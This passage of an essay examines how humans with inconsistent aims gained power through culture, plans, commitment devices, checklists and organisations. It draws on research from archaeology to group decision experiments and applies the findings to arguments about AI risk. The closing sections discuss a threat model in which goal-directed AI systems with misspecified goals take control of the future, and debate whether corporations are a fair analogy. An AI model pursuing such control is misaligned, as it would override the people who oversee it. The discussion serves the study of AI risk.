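where *α* is the skill typically lost in copying, *β* is how widely the copies vary, and *N* is the number of people who share what they know.

If *α* is 6 and *β* is 1, a population of 1,000 gains about 1.5 units of skill in a generation, while a population of 100 loses about 0.8. The two effects balance at about 227 people. A shrunken population can eventually settle at a lower level of skill, because people copy simpler techniques more accurately.

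Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), objecting in part that the effect disappears if people learn only from their parents. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already covered this. If people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly, but the population needed to maintain it stays the same. Population size stops mattering only if people never copy anyone better.

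The archaeological objection is harder to dismiss. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Comparisons between societies are also mixed. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes Mark Collard and colleagues' conclusion that more than two-thirds of the tests so far did not support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted the complexity of toolkits better than population density did. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 farming and herding societies and found that the larger societies had more kinds of tools and more complex tools.

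Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies used the wrong population size. A small band that often meets its neighbours can draw on everything they know, so the relevant number is how many people share information, not the census count. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless researchers also measure contact between groups.

Experiments have not settled the question either. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in groups of two to 16, and reported that larger groups did better. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and found that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues responded that the right level of analysis depends on the question. *The emergence of collective knowledge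 and cumulative culture* describes another experiment, in which people learning difficult skills such as tying complex knots made much more progress over the generations if they could watch five predecessors instead of one. But paper plane designs improved when each person saw one earlier plane and not when they saw two or four, perhaps because people could not keep that many designs in mind.

So it is uncertain how much population size matters, especially among hunter-gatherers. But the reply to the argument from incoherent humans needs only the weaker claim that people depend heavily on knowledge they could not have discovered alone. Franklin's crew and the Polar Inuit are evidence for this even if Henrich was wrong about Tasmania.

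### What had to change in individuals

Culture cannot explain all of human power, because other apes can live among people without starting to build on what people know. Something about individual humans must have changed before they could accumulate so much knowledge.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. Some tasks tested skills with physical objects, such as following a hidden reward when its container moved or using a stick to reach something. Others tested social skills, such as understanding a gesture or solving a problem after watching someone else do it.

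On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and orangutans about 59 per cent. Children were better at some of these tasks, but chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick. On the social tasks, children got about 74 per cent right, and both kinds of ape got between 33 and 36 per cent. Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that the difference between humans and apes is not simply "more cerebral horsepower".

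These apes had grown up in close contact with people, so a lack of human company is unlikely to explain their low social scores. But the testers were human, so the children were watching their own species and the apes were not. A chimpanzee might have learned more from watching another chimpanzee. The children tested were also toddlers, and older children may gain physical skills that no ape could learn, with or without much teaching.

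The experiment partly supports both sides. Individual ability had to change, as critics of cultural explanations say, but the clearest difference at this age is in the ability to learn from others. None of the 16 tasks measured whether a child or an ape had consistent aims.

Researchers can use a computer game to vary individual ability and social learning separately. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, asked 300 students to build a virtual totem pole in 45 minutes. Players started with six materials and could combine up to four items at a time, and successful combinations gave them new items to use. Even a basic log for the totem took at least eight successful combinations. Only 18 per cent of people playing alone built a totem, compared with 87 per cent of those in groups of six who could see how the others had made things.

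Derex and Boyd also ran the game with simple programs that combined items at random. The average scores were:

| | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Being in a group roughly doubled the programs' scores but multiplied people's scores by eight. People did better alone than the programs did in groups, which supports the view that ability matters. But people's advantage over the programs was about four times as large in groups as it was alone. If ability and culture multiply each other, neither accounts for a fixed share of human power, because the effect of each depends on how much there is of the other.

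A group of six also had six times the labour of one person, which explains some of its advantage. Sharing methods helped too. Players who could see only what the others had invented scored less than half as much as those who could also see how. Splitting six people into two partly connected groups of three did no harm. All of them built a totem, probably because the two groups explored different possibilities before sharing what they had found.

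The timing of human history also suggests that ability was necessary but not enough. Derex and Boyd note that the largest increases in technological complexity came well after people with modern anatomy appeared. *The acheulean handaxe* discusses the theory that an improvement in the brain, such as better working memory, sped up cultural change. An improvement about 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa by 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, but not why they then disappeared and later came back.

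### Great power with little individual coherence

If culture preserves knowledge, a society can become very powerful even though few of its members keep the same aim for long. The kayaks of West Greenland are an example. When guns arrived, hunters there found that a kayak drifted off course before they could aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which did not help, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, which was noisy and tended to come off. Some younger hunters made poor copies of the plate and hid them underwater out of embarrassment, and the submerged plates turned out to keep the kayaks steady. Over the next 50 years, other hunters improved the design into the modern keel.

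Each hunter who improved the keel only had to want a steadier boat that season, and nobody had to pursue the modern keel for 50 years. A hunter could have given up hunting the next year without destroying what he had added, provided somebody had copied it. As individuals, they did not need stability over time, and their preferences between other things could have been circular. They did need some execution coherence, since a half-built kayak is useless and a seal hunter who gave up after ten minutes would catch nothing.

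Accumulated culture helps explain how incoherent people could become so powerful, and it supports the argument's claim that people could gain power without first becoming more coherent. A group of AI systems might likewise build up dangerous knowledge without any one of them pursuing a goal for long. But the Greenlanders passed on a way of steadying a boat, which other people could use for whatever they wanted. A deliberate campaign also needs a way to keep its aim from changing. Knowing how to make a keel doesn't provide that, although writing can help individuals do it.

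Culture can also preserve mistakes. Boyd and colleagues point out that people who copy customs they don't understand will sometimes copy harmful ones, so a society's accumulated practices need not serve any consistent set of aims.

### A lone mind of human ability

It also follows that a mind about as capable as a person's would have little power if it were cut off from what others had learned. It would lack their knowledge and cooperation however coherent it was. Alice would still be looking for water even if she were a perfect utility maximiser. Franklin's men presumably wanted very much to stay alive and had two years to work out how, but more coherent preferences would not have taught them to find a seal's breathing hole.

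This is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that advanced AI resembles people in the relevant respects. If people's power came from their connection to a society, an AI without that connection would lack the trait that matters. Grace adds that we shouldn't expect even a well-connected AI to match a whole society just because it is somewhat cleverer than one person. Expecting such an AI to outdo the Manhattan Project by itself would be wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

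None of this shows that an incoherent AI would be safe. Alice is weak because she lives in the Stone Age, and an inconsistent person who moved from her time to Bob's would gain most of Bob's advantages without becoming more consistent. An AI that can read much of what people have written is already closer to Bob's position than to Alice's. Grace also allows that many AI systems might together be more capable than a large number of people. In that case we would be comparing two societies, and we could infer much less about what either could do from the inconsistency of any one member.

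## How do writing, plans, commitments and reflection keep people to their goals?

A Greenland hunter could lose interest in the keel after one season because other people would keep improving it. Many projects have nobody else to continue them. Suppose a botanist decides at 30 to record every wild plant in her county, which she expects to take ten years of weekends. In that time she will get bored, fall in love, and want to write an easier book about orchids instead. If people's drives shift as much as psychologists find, it is surprising that anybody finishes such a project.

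### Plans that resist second thoughts

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) that people form intentions about the future, instead of deciding each thing as it comes up, for two reasons. They may not have time to deliberate when the moment arrives, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

Such intentions usually belong to partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, so he has to work out how to reach the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he weighs speed against cost only after narrowing the choice to those two. His intentions have given him a problem to solve and ruled out some of the solutions. In the same way, the botanist with a ten-year plan has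 to choose which squares of the map to visit this summer, and then which bus to catch on Saturday.

Plans keep people to their goals only if people don't keep reconsidering them. Bratman thinks people gain a lot from sticking to a decision, and that the philosopher Donald Davidson obscures this by comparing an intention to "an interim report" based on one's present view of things. For example, someone on the way to a play may learn of a string quartet performing nearby that they would have chosen had they known earlier. But reconsidering takes effort, and they may have already arranged dinner and a lift home around the play. If the quartet would be only slightly better, they do well not to reconsider.

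People rarely calculate whether reconsidering a plan is worth the trouble. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges a habit by how well it serves the person's desires in the long run. It can therefore be reasonable to stick to a plan even when changing it would have been better. He restricts this defence to people who have not stopped to deliberate, because he does not want to recommend obeying a rule for its own sake. He conjectures that designers of an artificial planner might do without the restriction.

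Bratman's account explains how someone with changeable moods can have execution coherence. On a wet Saturday, the botanist checks whether the bus is running without reconsidering whether she still cares about plants.

### Binding and bargaining with later selves

Bratman's planner is mainly short of time, but other writers have concentrated on people who expect to want the wrong thing later. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ulysses foresees his will failing. Rather than strengthening it, he removes the option while he still can and relies on his crew to ignore his later orders.

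The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes how people can keep to their goals without external constraints. He treats a person's successive selves as parties to a bargain, each tempted to indulge and leave restraint to the others. A personal rule, such as never smoking before dinner, makes today's choice a precedent, because a person who breaks the rule today can no longer expect to keep it later.

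A present-biased person who values anything later than today at only 80 per cent of its amount will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $88 to them now. Suppose they will face the same choice next month and the month after, and believe that they will choose then as they choose today. Taking the $100 every time is worth $100 + $80 + $80 = $260 to them now, and waiting for the $110 every time is worth $88 + $88 + $88 = $264. So they wait, although their preferences have not changed.

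The bargain lasts only while the person believes that today's choice settles the later ones. If they persuade themselves that today is an exception, they are back to comparing 100 with 88. A vague rule, such as a resolution to smoke "less", is easier to evade than a clear one because nobody can say exactly when they have broken it. Rules can also make people rigid, because a single lapse seems to threaten the whole bargain.

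### A savings account with a lock

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test a way for people to bind themselves to a savings goal. The bank offered 710 clients an account that paid its ordinary interest rate but blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had chosen. Of these clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one, although the restriction would only be a drawback to somebody who never gives in to temptation.

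Each of them received a certificate and was encouraged to write a goal on it. The goal was most often a celebration such as Christmas. Most also bought a money box that only the bank had the key to. The box was easy to break, so the barrier was largely psychological.

In a survey before the offer, people chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women who were impatient about money today but patient about the same choice six months away were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the result was only marginally significant. Among men the difference was about 5 points and could easily have been chance. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that women, who manage the budget in most households there, may be more aware of the problem and have more reason to solve it.

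After a year, the people assigned to the offer, including those who declined it, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group. This was only about $8, but it was roughly 80 per cent of what they had started with. The estimate is imprecise, and the average gain was not clearly larger than in a third group, whom the bank's marketers had visited and simply encouraged to save. One wealthy saver can distort an average, so the share of people who saved more than before gives a clearer result. That share was about 10 percentage points higher than in the control group and 6 points higher than in the encouragement group.

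The lock stopped people from taking money out but did much less to make them save more. Half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and just two clients arranged automatic transfers. Six of the 62 people who had set a target balance reached it within the year. Another 110 accounts reached their chosen date, and clients renewed 109 of them. Some of those clients may have valued the lock, but others may have had only 100 pesos in the account and not bothered to close it.

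In a later Philippine trial, *When Commitment Fails*, clients also agreed to make deposits in fixed instalments and chose their own penalty for defaulting. On average, the account greatly increased bank savings. But anyone who overestimates their future resolve loses money to the penalty, so people also need to choose the contract well. J-PAL (2021), a network of poverty researchers, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

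### If-then plans

Locks are little use to the botanist, because she has to get out of bed and go somewhere. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a cue. For example, she might resolve that if the alarm rings on a Saturday, she will put on her boots. The plan is meant to make her act when the alarm rings, without having to decide again.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of if-then plans, which people make by writing or memorising one sentence. The average effect was large for so little effort. At 0.65 standard deviations, it would put the typical planner ahead of about three-quarters of people without such a plan.

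More recent estimates are mostly smaller. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) pooled 12 comparisons involving 2,399 adults, counting only plans that linked a definite cue to an action the person could take immediately. The planners reported eating 0.29 of a portion of fruit and vegetables a day more than people who had been encouraged to eat better without such a plan. These reports were not verified, and the recommended amount is at least five portions a day.

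Melum and Martiny-Huenger also list three earlier reviews of planning and healthy eating, whose estimates of the effect fell from 0.51 to 0.33 to 0.26. The last dropped to 0.12 after a correction for unpublished results. A much larger analysis by Sheeran and others, covering 642 comparisons in many areas of life, put the effect of clear if-then plans at 0.43. Melum and Martiny-Huenger object that its method favoured laboratory studies, in which researchers supply the plan, over studies in which people make their own. The analysis also found that plans worked better for people who strongly wanted the goal.

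Plans may be most useful to people with the least self-control. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 42 studies of if-then plans and found an average effect of 0.31, with larger effects in studies of younger children. They describe an experiment in which children had to avoid pressing a key whenever they heard a tone. An if-then plan helped children with ADHD but not the others. However, some research on older adults suggests that plans work only for people who already have some control over their attention and impulses.

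Automatic behaviour also has a drawback. *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* found that if-then plans helped people learn which response to make but then made them do worse on a test, probably because they had learned less about what outcome each cue signalled. Such plans are safest when people already know what the action will achieve.

### Checklists

People have to remember an if-then plan at the right moment, but they can read a checklist. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff read it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed, for instance, that they had the right patient, had given antibiotics in time and had counted the sponges.

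The researchers compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and the share with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps, a very direct measure of execution coherence. Staff carried out all the steps that applied for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and 57 per cent with it. Trained surgical teams, using the checklist while researchers collected data, still missed at least one step for 43 per cent of patients.

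The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes could explain part of the improvement. Ontario created a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death, or with no fall at all, but not with the halving found in the earlier study.

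Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations once the policy was established, but these reports may reveal little about what happened in the operating room. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where checklists were compulsory but staff fully completed only 39 per cent of them. Patients there had lower odds of dying only if the list was complete, though staff may have had less time to complete it in the most dangerous cases. Ontario did not require team training, which had accompanied the checklist in several of the successful studies. Staff in those studies may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

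A later randomised trial in Norway, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues), did find fewer complications with the checklist. Reviews of the whole literature also favour it, but González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, rated confidence in three of these reviews as critically low because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and assessed publication bias. Most of the studies they covered were observational. It seems most likely that a checklist helps a team that uses it to check things, and that a government can't make teams use it that way by requiring a form.

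### A debt that outlives the debtor

Writing can hold people to a commitment for much longer than an operation lasts. Around 1900 BCE, merchants from Assur, on the Tigris, sent tin and cloth by donkey to Anatolia and brought back silver. Much of this trade was on credit, between people who might not meet again for months. A scribe wrote the sum, the terms and the witnesses' names on a clay tablet and enclosed it in a clay envelope, which repeated the terms and carried the debtor's seal. If the parties disagreed, they could break open the envelope and read the tablet, which nobody could have altered. A debtor who paid got the tablet back and could destroy it.

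When a merchant died, the tablets stayed in his house, and his heirs had to sort out what he owed and was owed. A son might have to repay a loan he had never wanted or even known about. So the obligation was more stable over time than any of the people involved.

The clay records worked because courts could enforce the debts and the merchants had reputations to protect. No creditor holds the botanist to her notebook, so she can still stay home on Saturday. But the notebook keeps her first year's work usable in her tenth, when she will have forgotten most of it, and somebody else could use it to finish the flora if she died.

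### Does reflection make people coherent?

All these supports help people act on an aim they already have. Reflection might do something more basic, by removing conflicts between the aims themselves. Grace's agent with circular tastes in fruit, which tried to repair them and failed, is a warning that it might not. It started with

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples.

The list ranks oranges above pears directly, but also below them, by way of apples and bananas. Valuing the two equally gives

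apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples,

which is still a cycle. A trader could previously charge it three times a lap, for moving from apples to pears, from pears to oranges, and from bananas to apples. After the repair the trader can charge only twice, but can run as many laps as before.

The agent's mistake was to compromise. Turning any one of the three strict preferences into a tie leaves a cycle, while reversing any one of them removes it. If the agent had decided that pears were better than oranges, it would have had a consistent ranking, with pears first, then apples, then bananas and oranges tied. But someone who looks at only one pair at a time can't see this, and a compromise feels moderate.

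The case for reflection is that people can often consider more than one pair of options. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, a statistician who had helped found the modern theory of consistent choice, to choose between imaginary gambles. Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

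In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage explains how he came to see these answers as inconsistent. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so he thought they should not affect his decision. On the other 11, both choices offer the same two options: $500,000 on every ticket, or $2.5 million on ten of them and nothing on the eleventh. Savage reversed his second answer and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

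Savage's example suggests why reflection should tend to remove conflicts. Someone who finds a contradiction has a reason to remove it and can check whether the repair worked, but has no similar reason to add new ones. Bad repairs would then be occasional accidents in a process that generally increases coherence, as Grace suspects.

An incoherent agent that has lost money to the trader may see no reason to reform, since it considered every swap an improvement and could as easily decide that the money was well spent. People seldom reason like this. Most of the gamblers whom Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed about their reversals changed an answer. But they had an experimenter to point out the contradiction, and people who reflect alone may never find theirs.

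Reflection also works against planning. Reconsidering settled questions makes people's choices more consistent, but a plan helps people keep going through bad weeks because they don't reconsider those questions. A botanist who examined her deepest values every Saturday might end up with aims that fit together very well but never finish her book on a region's plants.

### What a person needs to begin with

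In the trials, each support added a modest amount of execution coherence, but the people who received it already had many others. The Philippine control group had bank accounts and calendars, and the surgeons had charts, training and colleagues before they got a checklist. The trials therefore did not measure how much people would lose without any supports. Over a ten-year project, that loss could be far greater than any effect in these studies.

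A person needs self-knowledge to adopt a support like a locked savings account, but not much coherence over time. The bank's clients had to want their goal on the day they signed, and to suspect that they would want it less later. The lock then kept their money in place through months when they might have spent it. Some of the 508 people who turned the account down presumably had no trouble saving, and others may have had trouble without realising it.

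Other people can supply the self-knowledge, as when a hospital imposes a checklist or a teacher gives a child an if-then plan. Such plans helped the children with ADHD, so weak self-control need not prevent a plan from working. Supplying the aim is harder. If-then plans help less when people care little about the goal, and compulsory checklists had little detectable effect in Ontario. These supports can make a brief resolve last for years, but somebody has to have it first. The botanist, for example, may need it only long enough to promise her local natural history society a book.

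## Are firms and states more coherent than their members?

If the botanist promised her natural history society a book and then lost interest, the society could find somebody else to finish it. It could keep the project going for fifty years, even if everyone who had voted for it had died or moved away. Firms and governments do the same on a larger scale, and they hold most of the power that people have built up. So the coherence of organisations may matter more than the coherence of the people in them.

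### Three judges and a builder

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that has beliefs about how the world is and goals for how it should be, and that acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. A group agent is an organisation that does this as a unit. For example, a company is a group agent if it expects the price of copper to rise, wants to protect its profits and therefore buys copper early. People waiting at a bus stop are not a group agent, even if they all want the same bus. List and Pettit don't think a group agent needs a mysterious group mind, because its beliefs and goals depend on its members and on how it combines their views.

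Combining views is harder than it looks. Suppose a customer sues a builder, who owes compensation if the contract banned work on Sundays and he worked on a Sunday. Three judges disagree:

| | Did the contract ban Sunday work? | Did he work on a Sunday? | Does he owe compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

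Each judge is logical, but the court as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Any procedure will sometimes produce contradictory answers or leave a question unanswered if it allows members to hold any logical combination of views, gives them equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

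The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict from them. The builder then has to pay, although two of the three judges think he owes nothing. This procedure also tempts judges to misreport their views. Judge B believes the builder took Sunday off, but can't persuade the others. If B pretends to think the contract allowed Sunday work, a majority will find that it did, and the builder will win. Alternatively, the court can vote only on the verdict. This respects the majority's view of the case, but leaves the court unable to explain its decision, because no majority rejects either premise.

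To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat group agents as agents in their own right. It also means that an organisation can be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent.

### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

The same thing can happen when groups gamble. Suppose three people vote on two choices. The first is between a sure sum and a good chance of a larger one. The second is between the same two prizes, with both chances divided by four. Expected utility theory requires people to play safe both times or take the risk both times. One member always plays safe, one always takes the risk, and one plays safe only when the sum is certain. The majority plays safe in the first choice and takes the risk in the second, so the group is inconsistent although two of its three members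 are not.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, calculate how often this could happen. If 30 per cent of people always play safe, 30 per cent always take the risk and 40 per cent switch, then 57 per cent of randomly chosen groups of three will switch. They also tested 156 students in groups of three. In the groups that decided by majority, members switched 39 per cent of the time when they first answered alone, 56 per cent when they answered as a group, and 43 per cent when they answered alone again. Groups that had to be unanimous showed a similar rise and fall. Since most of the extra inconsistency disappeared afterwards, it seems to have come from combining the votes rather than from anybody changing their mind.

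Discussion helped more when one answer was clearly right. Another task offered two lotteries decided by the roll of a die. When each lottery's outcomes were sorted from worst to best, one lottery was at least as good as the other at every position, but the layout hid this. Somebody pointed out the advantage in nearly 40 per cent of the groups. Those groups chose the better lottery much more often, and their members kept doing so when they later chose alone. The other groups did no better than people who had never been in a group.

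*On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) reports a similar experiment using a well-known question about a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. People had to say whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Without a reward for the right answer, 58 per cent of people who worked alone got it wrong, compared with 48 per cent of those who first discussed it with one other person and 26 per cent of those who discussed it with two. A $4 reward cut the error rates to 33, 13 and 10 per cent.

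These groups did better than individuals but didn't use everything their members knew. If one person who saw the answer could always convince the rest, a group would fail only when nobody saw it. Without rewards, that would happen in about 34 per cent of pairs (0.58 × 0.58) and 20 per cent of groups of three, but the actual error rates were higher.

Groups have less of an advantage over individuals when choosing between gambles with no clearly right answer. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, found that pairs were inconsistent in much the same way as individuals. Sadrieh (1999) reports that teams followed expected utility theory hardly any better than individuals did, but chose investments with higher expected returns and less risk. So a team can be better at making money without having more coherent preferences.

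*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews about 25 years of research comparing groups with individuals and finds mixed results for decisions that don't involve an opponent. Groups are less overconfident than individuals, for example. But a clearly inferior third option distorts their choice between two others more than it distorts an individual's, and they are more likely to keep putting money into a failing project. Members also tend to discuss what everybody already knows and leave out what only one or two of them know.

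### Patience by committee

We might expect groups to do especially badly with decisions about time, even if every member is consistent. Suppose Anna halves the value of money for each year she has to wait, while Ben doesn't mind waiting at all. They decide together by adding up what each option is worth to each of them. Offered £100 now or £130 in a year, they value the £100 at 100 + 100 = 200 and the £130 at 65 + 130 = 195, so they take the £100. Offered £100 in a year or £130 in two years, they compare 50 + 100 = 150 with 32.5 + 130 = 162.5 and decide to wait for the £130. When the first year is up, they will change their minds and take the £100. Neither would change their mind alone, since Anna always takes the £100 and Ben always waits.

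In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and L’Haridon, 2013), however, groups were more consistent than their members. Sixty people in Rennes chose between sooner and later payments, both alone and in groups of five, in three sessions held four weeks apart. As individuals they were mostly impatient, and their answers shifted from session to session. The groups held four anonymous straw polls before each final vote, and their decisions showed no significant inconsistency.

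The groups became consistent by becoming patient. Ten of the 12 mostly refused to accept any less money to get it sooner, and a group that values later money as much as earlier money can't be inconsistent about waiting. In 54 per cent of cases the group's decision was more patient than the member's own. When Denant-Boemont and colleagues simulated a planner who combined the members' own preferences, the inconsistency returned. The groups became consistent only because many members voted for something other than what they had chosen for themselves, as in the court that votes on premises. With only 12 groups, the study could also have missed small inconsistencies.

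### Groups against other groups

Groups differ from individuals more reliably when they face an opponent. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to a second player, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to give back. A purely selfish recipient would return nothing, so a selfish sender who expected this would send nothing. Groups send less and return less than individuals do (Conversable Economist, *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?*, 2012). Kugler and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the games they reviewed, and Charness and Sutter, in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), also conclude that groups play closer to what standard game theory predicts.

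Part of the reason is that groups understand the games better. But members also support each other in being selfish, expect other groups to be greedy, and can hide behind a joint decision. In one experiment reviewed by Kugler and colleagues, a single member who wanted to betray the other side brought the whole group along more than half the time. When experimenters gave people money to share with somebody who had no say, anonymous groups of three gave less than individuals. Pairs who met face to face and had to collect their payment in front of others gave more.

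A person in a trust game usually wants both to make money and to be decent. Groups tend to pursue only the money, which makes them more single-minded. They also often earn less than two players who trusted each other would have.

### Better-run factories

These groups were mostly strangers who spent about an hour together, without the managers, records and rules that coordinate people in a firm. *Does Management Matter?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of management practices at large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants helped some plants adopt practices that were already routine in well-run factories elsewhere, such as recording every defect, reviewing the records daily, servicing machines before they broke down and tracking yarn stocks. Productivity at these plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with control plants.

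The owners had wanted to make good cloth cheaply before the consultants arrived, so the improvement was in the firms' execution coherence. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, partly because the better firms grew little, as their owners were reluctant to let people outside the family run new plants.

About nine years after the trial, the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, although they were still well ahead of the control plants. Managers had left, and directors had been too busy to keep the practices going. A firm may therefore lose its habits when the people who run it leave.

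### Departments and routines

Even a well-run firm may have no consistent set of goals. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March describe a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. Sales staff want quick delivery and plenty of variety, production managers want long runs of the same product, and accountants want to keep inventory low. Cyert and March argue that firms mostly don't settle these conflicts. Each department works on its own problem and aims for a result that is good enough, and the firm attends to its goals in turn. It may keep production steady until customers complain, then rush out orders until costs rise, then return to steady production. Spare money and staff allow it to tolerate the contradictions.

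Graham Allison found similar disorder in governments. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), he studied the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy but then built the sites without camouflage, in the layout it used at home, which American analysts recognised in aerial photographs. This is what one would expect if different organisations each followed their usual routines. It makes little sense as one person's plan, though people usually explain such events as moves by two players who each have a plan. On the American side, the CIA and the Air Force spent days arguing over whose pilots should fly over western Cuba. Officials, some of whom wanted to bomb the island, settled on a blockade by bargaining.

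Allison may have exaggerated the disorder. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to listen to, so bargaining among officials matters less when a president cares about the result. President Kennedy cared a great deal about getting the missiles out of Cuba. His government kept to that aim despite the confusion, and the Soviet Union agreed within two weeks to remove them.

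### Coherent in some ways and not others

Organisations mainly add execution coherence and stability over time. They can replace people who leave, record their decisions, and pay staff to continue work that has become boring. Conversable Economist points out that someone who behaves irrationally in parts of their personal life can still be a useful member of a highly rational group at work. An engineer who can't stick to a diet may inspect bridges reliably for thirty years, because her employer schedules the inspections and someone checks her reports.

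Choice consistency improves when members can recognise the right answer, but voting can create contradictions in a group's choices that few or none of its members have in their own. Consistency across situations probably declines most. A person who makes one promise to a customer and the opposite promise to a colleague will usually notice the conflict, but in a large company the two promises may come from departments that never speak to each other. The United States government could protect the Rice's whale through one body and expose it to drilling through another without anyone involved being confused.

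This partly answers the objection that the argument from incoherent humans confuses incoherent individuals with powerful societies. A government is a single group agent, and in 1962 two governments with poorly coordinated departments could have killed hundreds of millions of people. So an agent can have great power without choice consistency or consistency across situations. But these governments could design, build and maintain thousands of nuclear weapons over decades, which takes far more execution coherence than any one person has. They are therefore poor evidence that an agent could be dangerous without execution coherence.

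### If corporations are safe, why not AI?

Grace uses corporations to question the whole case for expecting disaster from AI. Roughly, the case is that AI systems will pursue goals because goal-directed systems are useful, that their goals will differ from ours because nobody knows how to specify the right ones, and that systems more capable than people will then take control of the future. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want. They seek power and can do things no individual could. By the same reasoning, they should have taken over or destroyed the world, but most people regard them as a manageable problem, so the argument seems to prove too much.

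She expects people to answer that corporations are made of humans who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. She argues that these differences must then be part of the argument about AI. For example, someone who thinks corporations are safe because they are incoherent needs to show that AI systems will be more coherent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the difference between corporations and AI is intelligence. He replied on Twitter that "humans can't stack into superintelligent corps", and added that if they could, it would indeed be important to give those companies the right values. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) give a fuller version of this reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that a corporation contains only a small fraction of humanity,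 its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is hard. It therefore has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else, while developers can keep making AI systems more capable.

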